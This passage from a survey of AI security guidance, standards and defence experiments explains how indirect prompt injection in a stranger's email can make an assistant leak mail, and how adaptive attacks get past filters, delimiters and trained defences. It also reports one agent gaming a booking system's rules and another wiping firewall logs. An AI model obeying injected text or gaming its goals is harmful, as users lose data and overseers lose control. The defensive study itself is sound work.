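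The guidance cites prompt injection as an example of malicious input that operators should catch by validating and sanitising it. Validation works well for malformed data but less well for hostile instructions written in ordinary language.

### NIST's framework and generative AI profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is about governance and has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what the system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first and how. Security is only one of the qualities NIST wants organisations to pursue, which also include reliability, safety, privacy and fairness.

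Under the framework, the company would assign an owner to the email assistant, list whose mail it reads and what it can send, test it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These steps are sensible for any software, but the framework does not cover specific attacks on LLMs, so the owner would not learn from it that a stranger's email can act as an instruction.

NIST supplied some of that detail in July 2024 with the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). It names twelve risks and suggests just over 200 actions, each tied to a part of the framework. Many of the risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, environmental impacts and infringement of intellectual property, have little to do with application security. The entries on information security, data privacy, confabulation (confident false output) and third-party components are closer to OWASP's subjects. NIST explains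 direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, and one suggested action is to have testers attack the system with injections, poisoned data and attempts to copy the model.

Developers can use NIST's generative AI profile to decide what to test for, but it does not specify what result would be good enough or which design would improve it. It also does not rank its twelve risks, so each organisation has to set its own priorities. NIST is separately writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

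### Three editions of NIST's attack taxonomy

NIST's most technical document in this area is its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST released the first edition in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), a revised edition in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and a draft of the third on 9 November 2026.

The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and controls. The last criterion is the most useful to a developer, because it helps them focus on what an attacker can access. The table applies the four kinds of control to an email assistant.

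| What the attacker controls | Attacks this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Data poisoning | Plant web pages that a model developer will collect |
| Queries to the model | Direct prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt or of model details | Sign up as a user and ask for the hidden instructions |
| Resources the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Send the user an email |
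| The model itself | Model poisoning, removal of safety training | Publish a tampered model that the developer downloads |

Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker goals for generative AI: to disrupt the system, to make it produce what the attacker wants, to obtain private information, and to bypass restrictions on misuse. Indirect prompt injection can serve the first three. For example, an injected instruction can disrupt an assistant by telling it that it is not allowed to use its search function, or by making it replace letters with look-alike characters so that later calls to other software fail. Most discussions of indirect prompt injection concern stolen data, but a company that monitors only outgoing data would miss both of these attacks.

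The 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. In a presentation of the new edition, Vassilev said that the codes let people refer to attacks precisely and that companies could build compliance-checking products on them. The codes help two teams confirm they mean the same attack. They can also encourage a checklist approach, in which a company counts NISTAML.015 as covered because its product has some filter for it, however weak.

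#### What the editions say about mitigations

NIST warned from the start that the known defences were incomplete. SecurityWeek reported that NIST saw no foolproof way to protect AI systems and encouraged researchers to find better defences.

The defences in the 2025 edition include training a model to resist attacks, wrapping outside text in markers, paraphrasing inputs before the model reads them, and running a second model to detect harmful text. Vassilev and colleagues note drawbacks to most of these. Paraphrasing is expensive and can make answers worse. A detection model can itself be attacked, and it may fail on the same attacks as the model it monitors. Such overlap reduces the protection that a second layer adds. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model falls for 10%, then 1% get through when their failures are independent, but up to 10% get through when their failures overlap.

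They also cite theoretical results. One is that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. Another is that if training leaves a model any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Suppose training cuts the chance that an assistant forwards a confidential file from one in a hundred to one in a million. By this result, the assistant is still vulnerable. But the result gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to find the right prompt, which could determine whether the problem is daily or negligible.

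Vassilev and colleagues conclude that testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can close many routes of attack and raise the effort an attack requires, but that organisations that give models high-stakes work may need other measures too. They suggest using several LLMs with different permissions, or letting the model handle untrusted data only through a narrow, well-defined interface. They also criticise how researchers test defences. They want inventors to try seriously to break their own defences, because new ones often look very strong and then fail against an attack their inventors did not foresee. They also want results for security and usefulness reported together, because improving one often worsens the other.

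In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues had already recommended continuous evaluation after release because each test measures a model at only one moment. Operators who adopt continuous monitoring would still have to work out what to monitor.

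#### The 2026 draft

The draft third edition has a new number, SP 2400-102. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and it has a separate index for those attacks. The 2025 edition had a short section on agents, which described security research on them as still at an early stage. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) are taking comments on the draft until 18 December, so the codes could still change.

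The draft uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier editions used "artificial intelligence". The US government now uses this term for all AI, whatever a system's ability. The draft's keywords still include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also uses "SI" for systems that malfunction or come under cyberattack.

The draft's abstract keeps wording from the first two editions, offering methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. It also says the draft covers current challenges. NIST has therefore not moved towards claiming that developers can prevent these attacks outright.

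### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of techniques for breaking into ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a large table with a column for each tactic, meaning a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal. Each technique has a code and a description, and many link to mitigations and case studies.

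The attack on the email assistant would fall under several columns. The attacker writes the hostile text (resource development), hides it from human readers (defence evasion), and gets the model to follow it (execution). The assistant then searches the mailbox (collection) and sends the result to an outside address (exfiltration).

On OWASP's list, the same events would mostly fall under prompt injection, with excessive agency and information disclosure as contributing risks. The ranking is meant to help developers decide what to fix first. ATLAS gives rare and common techniques the same space, and its case studies include researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks, so counting them would not show how common any technique is. ATLAS is better suited to people who already have a system to defend. A testing team can use it to choose techniques to try, and a monitoring team can check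 which techniques would set off an alarm.

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy overlap, but they start from different places. Roughly, NIST's taxonomy draws on the research literature to describe what an attacker with a given kind of access can do, while ATLAS starts from the course of an attack.

### The NCSC's case that prompt injection will persist

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, made the agency's best-known argument on this subject in the December 2025 post that compared prompt injection with SQL injection. He starts by observing that the older injection flaws all have the same kind of fix, in which engineers enforce a distinction between instructions and data that the machine already made. Parameterised queries do this for databases, and some processors do it for memory by tagging regions with their purpose and keeping them separate.

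An LLM does not enforce a distinction between instructions and data. David C accepts that detection, training and marking text as data can make attacks harder, and cites Microsoft's work as an example of marking. But all three try to impose the distinction on a technology that does not make it, so he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

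The hedge is appropriate because the argument shows only that the known fix does not carry over, not that no fix can exist. A future model might have separate channels for instructions and data. The theoretical results in NIST's taxonomy support David C's pessimism about training and detection, but they do not cover software that limits what a model can do.

When a model can call tools, David C advises developers to estimate the possible damage by assuming that an attacker has direct access to those tools. If the organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Risk owners need to know that no product will remove that risk, and David C warns buyers about any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. For design, the post cites two 2025 papers on architectures that constrain a model's actions, one from Google and ETH Zurich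 and a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

David C also fears that as companies add generative AI to most kinds of software, they will face a wave of attacks like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults eventually made the flaw rare, but only after about a decade of breaches. The comparison may be optimistic in one respect, because web developers had a complete fix available once they were ready to use it.

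### The 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Its central, unusually restrictive recommendation is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Before automating a repetitive task, they should also ask whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is necessary.

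The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk group | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up. An attacker who controls a scheduling component exploits those old decisions and moves on to billing and refunds |
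| Behaviour | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both |
| Structural | Agents keep passing unclear tasks to each other until resources run short. One of them then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to the rest |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which one caused it |

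In the procurement scenario, the logs look normal because every action took place under the agent's trusted identity. Failed tool calls may therefore not reveal an attacker. An agent with too many permissions produces few failed calls, so monitoring for them works better once its permissions are restricted.

Much of the advice treats an agent like an employee account. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should keep a register of agents and refuse access to any not on it. Credentials should be short-lived. The system should check permissions again for each request, which would have blocked the attacker in the customer-support scenario. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs. The agencies give an email assistant that can write to any inbox as one example of excessive permission.

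The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval, a condition that OWASP's 2025 list lacks. Otherwise, an injected instruction could cause the agent to treat its next step as routine. Elsewhere, though, the agencies want agents to stop and call a person in "uncertain scenarios", which in practice may depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. That helps more with ordinary mistakes than with attacks, because a successful injection doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain.

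The agencies also recommend that organisations give an agent little access at first, expand it as evaluations go well, and take access away after failures. Organisations should also be able to undo what the agent does. A case in Australia that August showed why these precautions matter, although it involved no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Australian agency linked the case to the guidance's warning about specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend.

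Some of the advice is harder to defend. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents run on similar models and read the same hostile text, one message may fool them all. Vassilev and colleagues raise the same problem of shared failures with detectors. The agencies also advise organisations to keep to low-risk tasks, but organisations that did so would rarely need the document's approval procedures for high-stakes actions. Presumably the agencies expect many readers to ignore the restriction, since they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

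Current evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reflect real use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

### Agreement, emphasis and evidence

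All of these bodies treat AI security as an extension of ordinary security, and they all recommend modelling threats early, checking suppliers, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. The six agencies also advise against making AI security a separate discipline. The documents that cover LLMs in detail all say that filters and training reduce prompt injection without eliminating it, and that designers should plan for injections that succeed.

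Government publications differ on where to focus security efforts. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* concentrates on the servers and the model files. David C wants fixed safeguards that do not depend on an LLM. The six agencies also recommend such safeguards, but list them alongside filters, prompt wording and supervising agents without ranking them. The publications also differ on when to use an LLM at all. NIST's taxonomy makes no recommendation about how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. David C would rule out uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and the six agencies would rule out all sensitive uses. An assistant that reads a lawyer's mail might be acceptable under NIST's approach if the firm accepted the risk, but not under the agencies' approach.

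The taxonomy has by far the best evidence. It cites well over 400 items, many of them experiments, and readers can check its claims about particular defences. However, the evidence is mostly about attacks in research settings, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers use such different assumptions that their results are often impossible to compare. ATLAS provides case studies as evidence. David C's post relies on an argument about how models work and a few papers. The 2023 guidelines and the 2026 advice on agents rest mainly on the agencies' judgement. The 2026 advice links to many frameworks and standards, but its scenarios are fictional and it gives no attack success rates, even though results were available by then, including those from the US government's own tests of agent hijacking.

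The 2026 guidance alone contains more than a hundred recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and none comes with a measured effect, so it is difficult to know what to do first. Security chiefs had raised this problem before the guidance appeared. In slides from a January 2026 workshop on its planned cybersecurity profile for AI, NIST (2026) recorded that they were already fully occupied with current operations and would benefit from some prioritisation.

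## Formal standards and control catalogues

An organisation can ignore government guidance without failing an audit. If it claims to meet a formal standard, however, an auditor working for a customer, a certification company or a regulator can check the claim. How much the check proves depends on the wording of each requirement.

### What an auditor can check

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) follows the convention in standards of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company that ignores every "should" can still claim to follow the code.

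An auditor also needs evidence. The code requires developers and operators to publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report security flaws, and an auditor can check that the policy exists. OWASP's advice to mark outside content clearly as untrusted is harder to audit, because OWASP does not specify who must do it, what counts as clear or what record would prove it was done.

Advice can remain vague even when it is mandatory. The code requires that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it lists no attacks to test and sets no limit on how many may succeed. An auditor can confirm that the company considered such attacks, but the auditor and the company may still disagree about what "withstand" means.

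### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation makes decisions about AI, so certification applies to the organisation and not to any one product. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers similar topics but has no certification.

The company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must state in writing which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. After that, it audits itself regularly, has managers review the results, and corrects any problems.

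For the email assistant, an auditor could check whether the risk assessment includes hostile email and who accepted the remaining risk. If the company rated the risk as low because it trusts its filter, the auditor can question how it reached that rating, but the standard contains no attack success rate to compare it with. A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, because it may cover a different part of the company's business.

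### The UK code and the ETSI standards

A technical standard sets requirements for the system itself. The UK code and the ETSI documents based on it mostly set such requirements, although they also include organisational duties such as staff training. The UK government published the voluntary code on 31 January 2025 and planned from the start to submit it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents had supported that plan.

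The code has 13 principles, covering a system's life from design to disposal. Most name the parties responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy it. A company that builds an email assistant for its own staff is both a developer and a system operator.

ETSI issued its version of the UK code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) described it as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable principles. In December it became a European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The text stayed close to the UK code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Compliance is voluntary for companies unless a contract or law requires it.

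The European Standard also has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a requirement and 23 only make a recommendation. The division is sometimes odd. Operators must log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs, so an operator could comply without ever examining the record of an attack. Developers must test a system before they release it, but using independent testers is optional.

The introduction to the ETSI standard lists indirect prompt injection among the ways AI differs from older software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The examples in the provision on threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data. These examples are of limited use to a developer who rents a finished model.

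ETSI is leaving the detail to companion documents, including an implementation guide and TS 104 216, which covers how to assess conformity. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development. Without a shared method of assessment, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same assistant conforms. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* said a further report on the risks of generative AI was expected.

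### ISO/IEC 27090 and the control catalogues

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It is guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it, as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an article on a website about information security standards, lists at least a dozen threats in the standard, including prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning. The standard has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. One clause also discusses how the mitigations affect each other.

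ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents and design flaws. It also notes that the emphasis on detection may suggest that controls cannot work against unnoticed attacks. That is roughly true of alarms, but a read-only login stops an attacker from changing data even if nobody notices the attack.

NIST's control overlays have made less progress. They build on the general catalogue SP 800-53, which already covers least privilege and logging. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with extra guidance. An overlay for LLM assistants could explain what least privilege means when the account belongs to a program that reads email from strangers.

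NIST plans control overlays for five cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). The project page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, still lists only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025, so developers of LLM applications have no overlay to apply yet. Once the overlays are ready, organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

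The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 areas, from access management to model security, and it maps them to other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. It also shows which party is responsible for each control. This helps, for example, the developer of an email assistant, who cannot retrain a rented model but can decide what the assistant's account may do. Buyers can send suppliers a matching questionnaire, but suppliers answer it themselves, so the answers are weaker evidence than a test.

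The OWASP AI Exchange is a free, 384-page guide that volunteers update continually. It sorts threats by whether they arise in the input, during development, or in the running system. OWASP says the guide shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. ETSI lists the guide as a relevant publication under 10 of ETSI's 13 principles, which gives some outside support for its influence on standards more generally.

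The UK code builds on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, ETSI built on the UK code, and OWASP's volunteers contributed to several of the others. When all five documents recommend least privilege, they are largely repeating a shared view. That view may well be correct, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if the documents had been written independently.

### Cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these documents with legal force. Article 15 sets a cybersecurity duty that applies only to high-risk AI systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI that poses a significant risk to people in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate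 duties under Article 55.

Article 15 therefore does not cover an ordinary email assistant. It would normally cover the recruiter's tool described earlier, which a sentence hidden in a CV can bias towards the candidate. It might also cover the email assistant if the company adapted it to sort job applications.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't named, but hostile text from a stranger easily fits the general requirement. For example, a candidate who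 writes such text into a CV is a third party trying to alter the tool's output.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It gives the late arrival of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A system already on the market at the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. LLM applications change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them.

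Nolte and colleagues find much of Article 15 unclear. It does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle", and it divides failures by cause. When the recruiter's tool misjudges a candidate, the failure is a matter of robustness if a vague request caused it and of cybersecurity if a hidden sentence did. OWASP's entry on excessive agency does not divide failures this way. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most machine-learning research tests models alone. The Act's approach seems better for LLM applications, because many of the safeguards are in the software around the model.

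#### The supporting European standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by 30 April 2025. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it has met the matching legal requirements. Following ETSI's European Standard does not create this presumption of conformity.

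CEN and CENELEC's draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duty is *prEN 18282*. It entered the enquiry stage, in which national members comment and vote, on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. A European standard normally needs a second, formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure for AI standards that removes this vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so the first could still contain a flaw that reviewers have already pointed out.

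The draft defines indirect prompt injection, but its structure follows the list in Article 15. Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate subsections on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, while threats to generative AI share one clause of about a page. CEN and CENELEC define data poisoning to include tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. A malicious document in a RAG store could therefore count as either poisoning or injection, the same overlap that rharang criticised in OWASP's list.

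### The hostile email under five documents

The table applies five of these documents to the stranger's email. The UK and ETSI texts are nearly identical, so each of their two rows applies to both. The two rows on EU law assume that the assistant sorts job applications and is therefore high-risk.

| Document | Wording | What the developer must do | What an auditor could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
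| UK government's code | Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | List what the assistant may do in the mailbox, remove what it does not need and assess the rest | Whether the account's real settings match the list |
| ETSI's European Standard | "technical measures to reduce the risk through such oversight" | If the user's approval is a safeguard, build the approval step and check that it works | Whether the approval screen shows the true recipient and attachment |
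| Article 15 of the AI Act, as given by the European Commission | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Choose measures against hostile text that suit the harm it could do | Whether the measures exist and match the risk assessment |
| Draft standard from CEN and CENELEC | "justified by the provider in the technical documentation" | Identify the threat, choose and test measures, and explain any substitute for a measure that is out of reach | Whether the explanation and the test records exist |
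| ISO/IEC 27090, as described by ISO/IEC | "descriptions of how to detect and mitigate such threats" | Nothing; the developer may use the advice when choosing measures | Only whether the company did what it says it took from the advice |

The row on human oversight shows how a general requirement can lead to a good test. OWASP warned in 2023 that a compromised model may hide or alter what the user sees before approving an action. To test for this, an auditor could make the assistant prepare a message to an unexpected address and check whether the approval screen shows the address from the tool call or from the model's description. But the provision does not specify this test, and another auditor might only confirm that there is an approve button.

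ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about any threat they identify but cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell users. Nobody can fully resolve indirect prompt injection at present, so every developer of an email assistant should be issuing this notice. An auditor can quickly check that the notice exists, but it does little for users, who can't see hidden text in a message and still want their mail answered.

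#### Compliant but open to attack

Suppose the company tries to meet every requirement in the UK and ETSI texts. Its threat model includes hostile email. It has changed the assistant so that it can no longer delete messages, but the assistant can still search the mailbox and send mail because the product is meant to answer enquiries. The company tests the assistant with a fixed set of known injections, and the filter stops them all. It warns its users, logs every tool call and has an incident plan.

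A stranger then words an injection in a way that was not in the test set. The filter misses it, and the assistant finds a confidential message and sends it out. All the assistant's permissions were "required for functionality", because the company had decided what the function was. The company had also carried out the testing, and its log accurately recorded the theft. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the filter PIGuard stopped a fixed attack but not the generated ones, which suggests that this failure is realistic.

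An auditor could object that the system did not "withstand" the attack. But ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk despite the controls. If "withstand" meant that no attack could ever succeed, hardly any LLM application would comply, so it must mean something like reasonable resistance. The company can then argue that it met that standard.

The high-risk version is similarly open to argument. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, an analysis by a German research institute, separates criteria that have a yes-or-no answer from those that need judgement in context. The second group includes whether the cybersecurity protections are strong and appropriate and whether testing covers all relevant scenarios. Fines for non-compliance run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For most of the listed areas, including employment, the Act lets the provider carry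 out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outside examination of a recruiter's tool may come from an authority after something has gone wrong.

In the draft European standard, CEN and CENELEC allow for such failures, stating that its measures offer no guarantee against all possible attacks and aim only at an appropriate level of resilience. This is honest and consistent with what NIST and the NCSC say about prompt injection. It also means that a presumption of conformity will give little indication of how many injected messages a given product would act on.

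### General wording against narrow wording

Developers could fairly complain that these documents leave the hardest part, choosing technical measures, to them. A requirement that a system withstand attacks is of little help to a small company that has never seen one. Nolte and colleagues make a related complaint about the AI Act, whose vagueness makes it difficult to tell machine-learning practitioners what the law requires. Left to find their own measures, some companies will choose badly while believing that they comply.

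Defenders of general wording reply that narrower wording goes out of date, and the documents provide evidence for this. Much of Article 15's list of attacks dates from the Commission's 2021 draft, before ChatGPT existed, which probably explains why prompt injection is missing. The general sentence about third parties has aged much better, since it covers hostile email without amendment. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* notes that work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and attributes the slow pace to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. A list of approved filters from 2022 would have been useless by the time the standard came out.

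ETSI compromises by keeping the requirements general and putting the specifics in guides, which it can revise faster. But a company can ignore the guides and still claim to meet the standard. ETSI (2026) has also published TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous assessment, because a one-time audit is no longer enough for a system that keeps changing. Such assessment would detect that a supplier had replaced the model under an email assistant. It would not settle how much resistance to attacks is enough, because the requirement being checked would still be vague.

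The argument that narrow wording goes out of date quickly holds for requirements that name particular attacks or filters, but not for requirements about permissions. A standard could state, for example, that an assistant which reads mail from strangers shall not send anything to a new address until the user has approved that address on a screen the model cannot alter. An auditor could test this in an afternoon, and the requirement would hold however the attacker worded the message. A standard could also specify how to test without naming the attacks, by requiring testers to adapt their attacks to the defences and to report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed.

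Such a rule would forbid some products that people want, like an assistant that answers new customers by itself. It would also make no sense for an image classifier, and the UK, ETSI and ISO/IEC documents have to cover both image classifiers and chatbots. NIST's planned overlays, with separate sets of controls for assistants and agents, are better suited to such requirements.

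## Experiments on filters, prompts and model training

Most standards leave the choice of technical measures to the developer. The easiest measures to add try to stop the model from following hostile text: a warning in the system prompt, marks around untrusted text, a filter, or a model trained to resist it. Early tests used attacks written in advance, and some defences stopped nearly all of them. Since 2025, researchers have also tested these defences against attackers who adapt to them, and the defences have performed much worse.

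### How the controls work

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in documents and tool results. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The email assistant would receive the request to deal with new messages, then the stranger's email, then the request again, so that the last instruction it receives is legitimate.

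In March 2024, Keegan Hines and five co-authors proposed spotlighting, a technique that shows the model which text is untrusted. In the simplest version, the application puts delimiters around that text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker could imitate the closing delimiter, so stronger versions alter the text throughout, for example by replacing each space with an unusual character.

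A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that labels the main model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers typically train it on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Filters suit developers who rent a model and cannot change it, but they can miss attacks and flag harmless text. If an assistant reads 10,000 messages, one of them hostile, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the user loses about 100 harmless messages whether or not the filter catches the attack.

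A test that contains only attacks cannot measure how often a filter flags harmless text, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100% on it. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave 100 attack prompts to five versions of Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta. The versions caught between 7% and 76% of the prompts.

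Training changes the main model. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's request, then text from tools. The model is trained on examples in which these conflict so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. For example, if a stranger's email, read through a tool, asks the model to forward a file, the model should put the user's wishes first.

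In StruQ, short for "structured queries", the application puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. This resembles a parameterised query, except that the separation depends on the model's training.

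SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to inputs that contain an injection. One answer does the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction, and training makes the model more likely to give the first than the second. Meta SecAlign applies the method to Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model that can run agents.

### How AgentDojo scores attacks and defences

*AgentDojo* gives an agent simulated applications, such as a mailbox or a bank account, that change as the agent uses them. It pairs every user task in an application with every attacker's goal for that application, which gave 629 test cases in the first version.

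| Application | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one Workspace case, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address. The benchmark places the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look. After the run, one piece of code checks whether the answer was right and another checks whether the email was sent. If the agent counts the appointments correctly but also sends the code, the attack has succeeded and the agent gets no credit for the user's task.

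The benchmark uses ordinary code for its checks because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. Later versions have more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

The first experiments, in 2024, used a generic message that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The message succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the right names for the model and the user, and in about 23% when one of the names was wrong. An attacker who knows both names therefore has an advantage, and a test that gets one wrong can understate the attack's success rate by about half.

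Protect AI's filter cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it flagged so many harmless tool results that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Agents completed more ordinary tasks with delimiters or sandwiching, presumably because both put more emphasis on the user's request. AgentDojo already expressed doubt that sandwiching would work against an attacker who knew about it.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking tests that the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST later renamed CAISI, published in January 2025. The tests were based on the AgentDojo benchmark, which the institute had extended in *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The testers' new attacks succeeded more often than those that came with AgentDojo. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

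### Attacks designed to beat a particular defence

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences, including warnings, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing, three kinds of filter and extra training. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, half aimed at direct harm and half at stealing data. They assumed that the attacker could see inside both the agent and the defence, and used that access to compute text that would get past both.

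Every defence failed in more than half the cases. Even without a defence, only 9% of the original attacks had worked against one of the agents, which was built on the small model Llama 3 8B. A trained filter had detected 61% of the original attacks, but it detected only 1% of the new ones against one agent and 10% of those against the other.

These results have limits. Both agents ran on small open models, whereas few attackers can see inside a commercial product. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks. They compared the new attacks with the old ones but did not run the new attacks on undefended agents. Some of the increase may therefore come from better attacks in general, so the figures do not show how much the defences still helped.

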